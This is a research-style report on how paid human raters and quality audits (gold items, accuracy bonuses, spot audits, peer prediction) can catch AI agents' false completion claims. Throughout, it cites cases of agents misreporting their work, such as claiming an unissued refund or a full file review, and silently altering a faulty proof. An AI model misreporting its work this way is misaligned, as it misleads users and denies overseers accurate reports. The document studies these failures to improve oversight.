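# Rater pay and quality audits for catching AI agents' false completion claims

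## False completion claims and the people paid to check them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own, by calling tools such as a database or a command line, and then writes a message about what it did. Companies pay people to judge these attempts. The verdicts are used to evaluate the agents and often to train them, so it matters whether the people notice when the message is false. Crowdsourcing, which splits a job among many paid online workers, had to deal with careless checking long before agents existed, and it has four well-known tools for this: test items with known errors, bonuses for accuracy, spot audits, and pay for agreeing with other workers. It is an open question whether any of these would help people catch agents' false reports, or would mostly teach them to satisfy the test.

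*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. An agent tells a passenger that the reservation has changed, with a "refund of $686 processed to your card", but the airline's database has no record of the refund. This is a false completion claim, which means that an agent says it has finished some work when the records or the final state show otherwise. The passenger assumes the matter is settled until the money doesn't arrive.

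A rater is a person paid to judge an agent's output, such as this agent run (one attempt at a task, with its actions, tool outputs and final report). The instructions to hired annotators in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) give a fair idea of the job. Annotators of coding runs got the task, one requirement to check, and the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. They had to judge what the agent did and ignore what it said it would do, so they had to check both the tool call and its result. In the refund case, the rater has to read the whole record to be sure that it contains no call issuing the refund and no result confirming it. The coding runs in that study averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), and some went on for 180 turns.

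Reading at that depth is slow. Human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial agent. Annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) checked 20 research-agent runs claim by claim, and one pass took 25 to 50 hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours a run. Reading only the closing message takes a few seconds, so it is no surprise that people look for shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites earlier studies in which users took fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its unit tests.

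Suppose the rater approves the refund run, and the approval goes into training. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what earned the approval, in this case a confident sentence about a refund. A message admitting that the refund hadn't gone through would probably have scored worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one explanation for agents that overstate their work, but makes clear that its experiments do not test it. The paper does cite OpenAI, which traced o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Graders can be programs as well as people, so this is only indirect evidence about human raters.

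### Three ways to decide that a claim is false

Whether a claim counts as false depends on what it is compared with. Three studies from 2026 used different comparisons, so their headline rates are easy to misread side by side.

Advani compared agents' claims with the final state of their tasks, mainly using tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In tau2-bench, a program checks whether the database ends up as the task required. Of 9,876 public runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching each closing message for phrases of success ("successfully", "all set") or admission ("I cannot"), and found 616 false claims of success, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. False claims made up a little under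 half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also verify the state. Advani treats this contrast as a hypothesis because there was only one such domain.

In AppWorld, the second set of tasks in the same study, agents operate someone's personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database field at the end. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as successes. This figure covers two of the four agent designs. Advani excluded the other two because they recorded success every time they finished, so their entries carried no information.

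The final state is a good standard as long as the program that checks it is right, and sometimes it isn't. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed runs that the test scripts for OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, had marked as failures. They agreed that 34 of the runs had succeeded. In one, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. If an agent reported success in such a case, the report would be true, but a study in Advani's style would count it as false.

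Smyth and colleagues compared the claim with the agent's own transcript. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, asks coding agents to review 100 to 519 files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service or vet a collection of proofs. All the files fit into the model's context window, so lack of room doesn't explain skipped files. Under the lenient coverage rule, a file counts as touched if a single line unique to it ever appeared in a tool output. Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and 67.9% of these left at least one file untouched. In 152 of these 774 incomplete runs the agent admitted the gap, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 409 it explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. Only the 409 fit the definition of a false completion claim used here, because in the other 213 the agent didn't state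 that the work was complete. The files also contained deliberately planted defects, which agents missed 58.2% of the time in runs with an explicit false claim and 32.4% of the time in runs that touched every file.

These rates come from scenarios that Smyth and colleagues designed to make thorough review difficult, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

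Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real use instead. They sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared every checkable claim with the conversation and tool outputs up to that point. A claim was unfaithful if it contradicted these records or went beyond what they established. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. This category is broader than false completion claims, as it includes wrong counts and unsupported explanations of a bug. In a separate collection of 339 claims, most of which agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The two percentages can't be multiplied together, because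 the second collection contains only errors that somebody noticed. Yang and colleagues also warn against reading 37.24% as a rate for coding agents in general, because the developers had volunteered their logs and some claims could not be settled from the records.

The $686 refund fails under all three rules, but in other cases the rules give different results. An agent that says it has read every file, skips a third of them and still delivers a correct brief would fail a check of its transcript but pass a check of the final state. The reverse happened in one of Yang and colleagues' cases, where an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". A check for invented actions would have found nothing, because the agent had done all of those things. But it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user cared about hadn't been updated.

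A rater can apply the transcript rule using only the record on the screen, but may need facts from outside it to apply the final-state rule. An employer who wants to check the rater's verdict needs those facts too. They are the ground truth, meaning what actually happened, established independently of both the agent's report and the rater's judgment.

The denominators also differ. Advani's 616 false claims are 36% of failed runs but 6% of all runs. The 409 in OverclaimBench are 53% of incomplete runs and 36% of all runs. Raters usually see both successful and failed runs and don't know beforehand which are which, so the relevant rates are those for all runs.

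### Being right 93% of the time and catching nothing

Three rates describe how well a rater does. The detection rate is the share of false claims that the rater catches, and the miss rate is the share of false claims that the rater approves. (Some papers call the miss rate a false positive rate because they treat approval as the positive verdict.) The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the rater rejects. A fourth rate, the base rate, describes the work being checked. It is the share of false claims among all the claims the rater reviews.

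Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a rater, as Advani's tau2-bench counts show. There were 8,146 successful runs and 616 false claims of success. If every successful run ended with a claim of completion, which is likely for most but which Advani did not check, a rater faces 8,762 claims, 7% of them false. A rater who approves them all without reading them is right 93% of the time but catches no false claims. If all 361 ambiguous failures were also false claims, that rater would still be right 89% of the time.

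| Rater | False claims caught (of 616) | True claims rejected (of 8,146) | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 93.0% |
| Catches half, rejects 1 true claim in 100 | 308 | 81 | 95.6% |
| Catches half, rejects 1 true claim in 20 | 308 | 407 | 91.8% |

The rater in the bottom row kept 308 bad reports out of training but has lower overall accuracy than the rater who did nothing. An employer who pays by overall accuracy would wrongly pay the idle rater more. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims approved. On this measure, the idle rater scores 50% and the rater in the bottom row scores 72.5%.

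The base rate also varies widely across the domains pooled in the 7% figure. Based on Advani's counts, it is about 11% for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for telecom. A rater on the telecom queue would see one false claim in roughly 240.

When false claims are rare, it takes a large bonus to make careful checking worthwhile for raters. Suppose a right verdict earns a bonus *b*, a check takes time and effort that the rater values at *c*, and the check always gives the right answer. Checking brings *b* − *c*, while approving blindly brings *b*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate of false claims. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *b* is larger than *c*/*p*. With a ten-minute check and a base rate of 7%, each right verdict would have to earn more than 140 minutes' pay. On the telecom queue, it would have to earn about 40 hours' pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*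 (2026) builds on a formal version of this result by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that the accuracy pay needed to keep a human checking grows without limit as an AI system gets more accurate. The paper proposes "sentinel auditing", which makes the rater's incentive depend on how often the employer audits rather than how often the AI errs.

### The four tools

A gold item is one whose correct verdict the employer already knows, mixed into a rater's normal work so that the rater can't tell it from the rest. Employers often create gold items by planting errors, which also lets them set the base rate of known errors instead of waiting for the agent to make some.

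An accuracy bonus is extra pay that depends on how well a rater's verdicts match known answers. It gives the rater a reason to be accurate, though the example above shows that its effect depends heavily on which kind of accuracy it pays for.

In a spot audit, the employer picks some of a rater's finished verdicts, at random or on suspicion, and checks them against ground truth. The audited work is real, so the rater has no artificial tasks to recognise, but each audit costs at least as much as doing the rating properly once.

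Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their reports with those of other raters, without using ground truth. This makes it relatively inexpensive when ground truth is costly to obtain, but it is unclear what happens when all the raters believe the same confident, false closing message. Language-model judges also tend to believe such messages.

Each of the four can encourage gaming, which means earning the pay or passing the test without doing the checking it was supposed to reward.

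### Effort and ability

A rater can miss the absent refund because they didn't read the tool calls, or because they read them and didn't understand them. Pay directly affects only the first cause. In economists' experiments, bonuses tend to work on tasks that people do better when they try harder, and it isn't clear how far that describes judging agent runs.

The most detailed evidence comes from a laboratory study of programmers who oversaw an agent's work as its users and got no bonus for finding errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but passed the available checks. The instructions told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the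 defect in 28 of 71 cases.

Some of the results seem to depend on effort. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although repairing the code must account for part of the difference. Success rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions had fared. Either practice or vigilance could explain the improvement. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are tiny, but they bear on how often an employer would need to remind raters that errors exist.

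Other results suggest that ability mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Some participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it, which a bonus would not have prevented.

Participants' confidence complicates both explanations. In 79% of the missed cases with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who is already sure has little reason to look again, even for money. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of a computer-use agent, also found that a redesigned display of the agent's steps helped participants locate errors faster and made them more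 confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Professional annotators make simple slips as well. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that human annotators of an earlier benchmark had passed as successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. One task asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had stopped at a screenshot from a phone. Spotting that takes a second look and hardly any expertise. (Eight in thirty is the share of approvals that were wrong. It is not a miss rate, which would need to count the failures that the annotators caught.)

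If raters lack the ability to judge the work, an employer can choose different raters. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes a pilot test of nine candidate annotation teams, four for research reports and five for coding runs. The researchers then hired the most accurate team for each. The team hired for coding runs later scored 94.8% in balanced accuracy, against 86.2% for the researchers' internal group. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between these two groups and because the researchers had removed ambiguous items beforehand. Still, they suggest that people can judge long agent runs well given the right background and enough time, which here was about 500 hours for 2,458 judgments. A pilot test uses gold items to select raters by ability, so it can work without making anyone try harder.

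### No direct trial

No published trial seems to have tested any of the four tools on raters who judge agents' completion claims, though a search of preprints may have missed one. Studies that hire people to judge agent runs generally try to ensure quality by selecting raters and having several label the same run, without comparing incentives. In *OSReward* (2026), for example, three annotators label each run independently, and if they disagree, two senior reviewers examine the run together and decide. This is probably a sensible way to get reliable labels, but the study can't show whether different pay or a different audit rate would improve them, because it didn't vary either.

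The closest thing to a trial concerns human raters of AI output more generally. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) repeated a rating experiment with a bonus for accuracy. Raters working without AI assistance were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.30). With AI assistance, the bonus groups did slightly worse, but again not significantly. These results are discouraging for bonuses, but unassisted raters were more accurate with the bonus on the items the model had got wrong, which are the closest counterpart to false completion claims. When most items are correct, an overall average can hide this kind of improvement, and it can also make a rater who approves everything look accurate.

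Most of the other evidence on the four tools comes from tasks such as finding typos or grading coursework. Applying it to agents' reports requires an inference, which is weaker the more the task depends on reading a long technical record.

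## Test items with known errors: CrowdFlower's gold data and OpenAI's planted bugs

Gold items are probably the most common way to check crowd workers. They are harder to make from agent runs, because the agent's false claim must be one that a careful reader of the record can disprove but a careless reader will miss. CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company, and OpenAI both used items with known errors and published fairly detailed accounts of how they did so. In both cases, the choice of items seems to have affected which errors the checkers later caught.

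### CrowdFlower's product searches

CrowdFlower passed small online jobs to workers on several marketplaces, including Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes one such job, in which raters labelled each product in an online retailer's search results as matching the search, not matching, off topic or spam. Someone who searches for an iPhone probably wants the phone, so an iPhone case counts as "not matching". The job paid 20 cents for 25 products.

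Before earning anything, a rater had to get through 20 products whose labels CrowdFlower already knew. After that, five more known products came with every 20 ordinary ones. A rater who got one wrong immediately saw the right label and an explanation. CrowdFlower warned raters whose accuracy on the known products was too low, and blocked those who kept getting them wrong.

This system teaches raters as well as screening them. Other employers keep their gold items secret and use the results only afterwards. Le and colleagues cite a project on categorising movies that gave less weight to workers who made more errors on hidden gold items. This raised the accuracy of the final labels from 95% to 99.8% without requiring anyone to check more carefully. Some employers instead show gold items openly as training material. In *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can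 help*, this improved the accuracy of the boxes that raters drew around objects in pictures by 7%.

Le and colleagues had noticed that raters picked up the mix of answers in the gold items and applied it to everything else. If 80% of the answers seem to be A, a rater in a hurry can answer A every time. To measure the effect, they ran five versions of the job at once, with the same instructions and pay, and randomly divided 255 people among them. In all five versions, the correct label for 82.67% of the ordinary products was "not matching". The versions differed only in the share of gold items whose correct label was "not matching", which ranged from 8% to 84%.

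| "Not matching" share of gold items | Accuracy of individual raters | Other products that the majority vote wrongly labelled "not matching" |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 35% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 32% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 30% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 30% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 42% |

The last column follows from the paper's precision (how often a "not matching" label was right) and recall (what share of the products that deserved the label got it). It is the closest figure here to a miss rate for false completion claims, because "not matching" was the usual answer, as "the claim is true" usually is for agent runs.

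Individual raters were most accurate when the gold items had the same mix as the real work, but this was partly because they gave the usual answer more often. A person who always gave that answer would have been right 82.67% of the time, which is higher than every average in the middle column. The majority vote of several raters was most accurate, at 87.67%, when 47% of the gold items were "not matching". With the realistic mix, it was right 85% of the time and missed more of the unusual products.

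Balanced gold also led individual raters to raise more false alarms, in the terms used for agent runs. Those who trained on it mislabeled 23% of the products that really were "not matching", compared with 17% for those who trained on the realistic mix.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages, because the experiment is small. Between 17 and 37 people passed the training in each version, each mix ran only once, and the paper reports no significance tests. Some raters may also have remembered earlier versions of the job, in which about 80% of products matched. The figures for individual raters that correspond to the last column are less regular. They are about 28% when 47% of the gold was "not matching", and between 34% and 40% with the other mixes.

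Le and colleagues also warn that repeat workers can learn the gold items, so an employer needs a steady supply of new ones. *Programmatic Gold* (2011), by Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues at CrowdFlower, offered a way to produce them cheaply. A program alters items known to be correct to create particular types of error. For the product searches, it might replace an iPhone with an iPhone case. Because the program made the change, it can also show the rater exactly what was wrong. Oleson and colleagues reported that the method reduced manual work and improved results overall.

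### OpenAI's planted bugs

A program can create a test item with a known error by swapping a phone for a phone case, but planting a subtle bug in code usually takes a programmer. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) needed such bugs to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code. OpenAI hoped it would help the contractors whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT. Unaltered ChatGPT answers were less useful because many contained no serious error, and contractors could struggle to tell whether a comment about an obscure problem was right.

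Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran a model critic on the altered code and tried to produce bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the models to find. The team then trained classifiers to distinguish altered from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

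Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. (The paper gives the catch rates only in a chart.) Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working without help.

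McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance. Contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A bonus might lead to longer reviews, but it wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. The contractors also weren't rushing. The answers in the training data averaged only 300 to 400 tokens, while the coding runs described earlier averaged about 49,000. If 50 minutes isn't enough to find a planted bug in a page of code, ten minutes on an agent run may well not be enough to find a subtle false claim. The comparison is rough, though, because a missing tool call is easier to recognise than a subtle bug.

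In a separate experiment, critiques from an early model did not significantly help contractors pick the working one of two solutions to a programming competition problem. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose, without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't find the bugs itself.

#### Planted and natural bugs

The planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than the natural bugs in the study. But the natural bugs came from answers where an earlier contractor had already pointed out the problem, so the comparison leaves out every natural bug that people missed, and those matter most to an employer worried about false completion claims. The result therefore doesn't establish that a rater who catches planted bugs will also catch the errors in real work.

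OpenAI's researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever it pointed out a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. These results show that the original raters had missed some serious errors. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had pointed out a problem.

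Training on planted bugs also shaped what CriticGPT looked for. Compared with ChatGPT, the version without an added search step did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. CriticGPT clearly adapted to its test items, even though people had written a varied set of bugs by hand. The effect on human raters is probably weaker, because they see far fewer examples than a model in training.

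#### Newer models as reviewers

CriticGPT received a short piece of code and commented on all of it, whereas more recent agents have to decide what to read. In OverclaimBench, a file-review test from 2026, Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to establish it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Together with the overall miss rate, these figures imply that agents hadn't fully read the evidence for roughly four in five of the defects they missed. Requiring agents to hand parts of the reading to subagents, rather than work alone, raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

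In one check, a model received a single mathematical proof with a faulty step and had to say whether it was ready for sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It apparently described the proof it expected to see. A rater who expects to see a refund call after a flight is cancelled might make a similar mistake, though the study didn't test human readers.

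An employer could therefore use a model to point raters to suspicious parts of a run, but would still have to make sure the model had read the whole record.

### Building a gold item from an agent run

None of these studies made gold items from agents' completion claims, but their methods suggest a way to do it. The airline refund can serve as an example.

The starting point for a test item is a successful run whose final state is easy to check. For example, the agent may have changed the reservation, issued the $686 refund and told the passenger so. A program can confirm that the refund is in the database, but a person should check too, because such programs are sometimes wrong.

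To create a test item with a false completion claim, it is better to start with a run in which the agent succeeded, keep its closing message, and change the earlier steps so that the claim is false, even though there are plenty of failed runs. The alternative is to take a run in which the agent admitted that a refund had failed and rewrite its last message to claim success. But if the original run is the matching true item, raters could tell the two versions apart from the closing message alone, and might learn that confident messages are the false ones.

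The employer can then make the claim false by returning the simulated airline to its state just before the refund, leaving out the refund call, and rerunning the remaining calls so that their outputs reflect the missing refund. Deleting the call from the transcript by hand would be easier, but a later account lookup might still show the $686, making the record inconsistent. Each item should contain one false claim, and the employer should note exactly which parts of the record disprove it.

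The errors should resemble real agent failures. The agent might never make the refund call, ignore an error message from that call, or send the money to the wrong card. A program could produce many items of each type, as in *Programmatic Gold*. CriticGPT's blind spots are a good reason to keep adding new types, especially ones based on real false claims that raters approved.

The employer then has to confirm that raters can see the evidence, which is easy to get wrong when the error is something that didn't happen. If the airline's booking tool refunds fare differences automatically, the lack of a separate refund call doesn't show that the customer wasn't refunded. The instructions would have to explain how refunds work, or the record would have to include a later lookup that shows no refund. If the rating screen cuts off long tool outputs, even a careful rater might fail the item, and the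 employer would blame the rater for a fault in the test.

The last step is to pair the false item with a true twin, here the original run. Both versions have the same task and closing message and are almost the same length, so a rater has to use the record to tell them apart. The employer can also use the twin to identify raters who have learned to reject anything that looks like a test. No rater should see both versions of the same run, since the difference would be obvious, but every rater should get true and false items from different pairs. The employer can then estimate a false alarm rate as well as a detection rate.

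#### Checking that the item works

OverclaimBench has a useful method for validating planted defects. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues described each defect in a registry and listed every file and line that a reader would need to identify it. They then gave a model only the relevant files and checked that

- it reported the defect when all the evidence was there,
- it did not report the defect once they had removed or repaired it, and
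- when the evidence covered several files, it did not report the defect from an incomplete set.

For the refund, a reviewer would get the closing message and the relevant part of the record. The reviewer should reject the false version and accept the true twin. If the refund call and the account lookup are both withheld, the reviewer should answer that there isn't enough information. If the reviewer rejects the true twin, the agent probably made some other mistake in that run, and the pair is unusable.

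OpenAI asked for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, which is compatible with requiring gold items to be clear. A good gold item is clear to anyone who looks directly at the evidence but easy to overlook in a full run. The employer can test for both by showing some reviewers the relevant extract and others the whole record. OpenAI's classifiers suggest also checking whether a model or a person can pick out the altered runs without assessing the claim. If they can, raters may learn to do the same.

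An employer that uses a model to validate the items may discard every false claim the model can't recognise, though human raters could be most useful on those claims. When the model misses the error in an extract, a person who knows the task should check the item before the employer discards it.

Raters should also say why they rejected a claim, ideally by pointing to the missing or failed call. Otherwise the employer can't tell a rater who found the problem from one who is suspicious of everything. McAleese and colleagues scored reviews partly on whether they identified the planted bug, and contractors agreed more on this than on other questions about quality. The person who planted the error should not do the scoring, because contractors in OpenAI's study tended to rate their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did.

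### How many false claims to plant

People are bad at finding things that seldom turn up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this problem in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with baggage screening and mammograms in mind. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), misses in their experiment rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes one explanation, that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets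 and feedback, which also raised false alarms. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 users of an image-labelling app decide whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when these made up 20% of the images than when they made up 50%, and the habit carried over to the next set of images. Sets without feedback had no significant effect on the next one.

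Looking at a picture is different from reading an agent's transcript, but in both tasks people risk stopping too soon. A rater who has just approved 15 honest runs has little reason to read all 180 turns of the sixteenth. Planting false claims should help by making them less rare.

Raters can catch more false claims just by becoming more suspicious. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted targets in simulated breast screening. Participants said yes more often, so they found more of the targets, but their false alarms rose almost threefold. They were no better than under double screening at distinguishing images with a target from images without one.

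For agent runs, extra suspicion might still be worth having if a second person rechecks the rejections. Suppose that 7 of 100 claims are false, and that planted items raise a rater's detection rate from 50% to 75% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 6%. The rater now catches about two more false claims and wrongly rejects about four more true ones. Rejections rise from about 5 to about 11, few enough for a second person to recheck them all. To find the false claims that the rater approved, someone would have to reread the other 89. Without the recheck, the extra false alarms would penalise agents for work they had done.

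Suppose a queue includes gold items at Le and colleagues' rate of five for every 20 ordinary ones, and half of the gold items are false claims. If 7% of the ordinary claims are false, 20 of them contain about 1.4 false claims, and the gold items add another 2.5. About 16% of the claims the rater sees are then false, and almost two-thirds of those are planted. On the telecom queue described earlier, where only one claim in roughly 240 is false, about 10% of the claims the rater sees would be false, and 97% of those would be planted. A rater there would learn what a false claim looks like almost entirely from examples the employer made up. If those all had the same flaw, the rater could pass every test by checking only for that flaw.

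Planting very few false claims also has a drawback, because the employer then learns little about each rater. If a rater catches 15 of 20 planted false claims, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. At CrowdFlower's rate, with half of the gold items false, a rater would review 160 ordinary claims before reaching the twentieth false one. At ten minutes per item, including the matching true items, that takes about 33 hours. If the employer planted only one false claim per 100 ordinary ones, it would take more than 330 hours.

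A reasonable compromise is to separate practice from measurement. Raters could begin a session with a short block in which about half of the claims are false and each answer gets immediate feedback. The employer could then mix in gold items at a lower rate, without feedback, to measure the raters' performance. Le and colleagues' results support the balanced mix for practice, and Wolfe's 2022 study suggests its effect would last at least into the next block. It is unclear how often raters would need a new practice block. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to become less vigilant after a single correct task, but that finding rests on very few cases.

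Pay might have some of the same effect as extra false items. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) compared equal and unequal rewards for finding common and rare targets, and found that unequal rewards helped people detect the rare ones faster and more accurately. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, though, the effect of rarity was stronger. An employer who pays extra for each false claim caught may therefore still need to plant enough of them to keep raters looking.

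## Golden questions with a bonus: the 2025 study of preference raters

CrowdFlower used its gold items to train raters and to block those who kept failing. An employer can also pay a bonus to everyone who gets enough of them right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out how a self-interested rater would respond to such an offer, then tested one on 90 people. They studied preference raters, who see two answers from a language model and pick the better one. Companies train models on these choices, as they do on verdicts about agent runs.

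### A wage, a bonus and a pass mark

Liu and colleagues use a number, θ, to represent how carefully a rater works, which the company can't see. In the simplest version of their model, θ is the share of items the rater considers, and the rater answers the rest at random. If every gold item has an obvious answer, the rater gets right all the gold items they consider and, on average, half of the others, so the expected share of right answers is (1 + θ)/2.

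The company estimates the rater's effort from their answers. The estimate, θ̂, is the effort level that would make those answers most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). For example, if a rater gets 18 out of 20 answers right, or 90%, the estimate is 0.8.

The company offers a base wage *W*, plus a bonus *B* if θ̂ is at least the pass mark τ. The rater knows these terms and chooses the θ that gives the highest average value of *G*(pay) − *E*(θ), where *G* is how much the rater values a sum of money and *E* is how much the rater minds the effort. The company wants the best balance between good data and low wages.

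Liu and colleagues assume that each increase in care is at least as burdensome for the rater as the one before, and that raters dislike risk. Because even a careful rater will sometimes fail the test through bad luck, raters want higher pay to make up for that risk, so errors in the test cost the company money. If the company could observe θ directly, it could pay for exactly the effort it wanted, and luck wouldn't affect pay. Liu and colleagues analyze how close a test with *n* gold items can get to that ideal.

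### Why raters settle just above the pass mark

If a rater's effort stayed fixed at some level above the pass mark, using more gold items would bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the chance of wrongly failing the rater would fall exponentially in *n*, the number of gold items.

But a rater who is almost sure to pass can try a little less on every item and barely change the chance of getting the bonus. So as the company adds gold items, the rater's effort falls towards the pass mark, shrinking the distance that had to stay fixed for the exponential result to hold.

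Liu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable pass mark and bonus, the company can still get the effort it wants, but that the variance of the test outcome then falls only as 1/√(*n* log *n*). The outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so when failures are rare, its variance nearly equals the chance of failing. They also show that in some cases no other pass-or-fail rule improves on this rate. In these cases, the company's loss compared with the ideal shrinks equally slowly.

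The proof is easiest to follow when the gold scores are normally distributed. A little more effort greatly raises the chance of passing if the rater is close to the pass mark, but hardly raises it if the rater is far above. This benefit, plotted against effort, forms a bell curve centred on the pass mark. The rater stops adding effort at the point above the pass mark where a little more stops being worth it. More gold items make the curve taller and narrower, which moves this point closer to the pass mark. With *n* gold items, the distance between them shrinks roughly as √(log *n* / *n*).

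An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each gold item gives a quality score that varies by 10 points (one standard deviation) around the rater's true average. The rater would average 60 without trying, the pass mark is 70, and each extra point costs the same effort. The bonus is worth as much to the rater as 20 points of effort. The formula in the proof then gives these results:

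| Gold items | Average quality the rater aims for | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.3 | 4.8% |
| 100, if the rater keeps working as before | 73.3 | 0.04% |
| 100, once the rater has adjusted | 72.0 | 2.1% |

Quadrupling the number of gold items cut the rater's risk by a little more than half, but also made the rater slightly less careful. To keep the average at 73.3, the company would have to raise the pass mark to about 71.3. An employer who adds gold items without raising the pass mark could end up with worse work.

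The general rate behaves similarly. With natural logarithms, 1/√(*n* log *n*) falls from 0.11 at *n* = 25 to 0.047 at *n* = 100, a factor of about 2.4. Only this ratio is meaningful, because the rate leaves out constants that depend on the bonus, the cost of effort and the noise in each item, so the values themselves are not probabilities. If the errors shrank exponentially with *n*, an error of one in 9 at *n* = 25 would become about one in 6,500 at *n* = 100. At the general rate, a tenfold reduction from *n* = 25 takes about 1,140 gold items.

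### How far the result applies

Raters in the study's experiment had no chance to settle above a pass mark in this way, because each got only two gold items and the experiment didn't vary that number or the threshold. The result is a prediction about raters who know the terms and can judge their chances of passing. New raters can't judge their chances, though they may learn to after a few months of passing easily.

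The prediction also holds only if raters dislike risk. If they don't, one gold item is enough in theory, because only the average payment matters to them. Most people are probably close to indifferent about risk when the bonus is 50 pence. They are likely to care more if they could lose a month's bonus or their account by failing a test.

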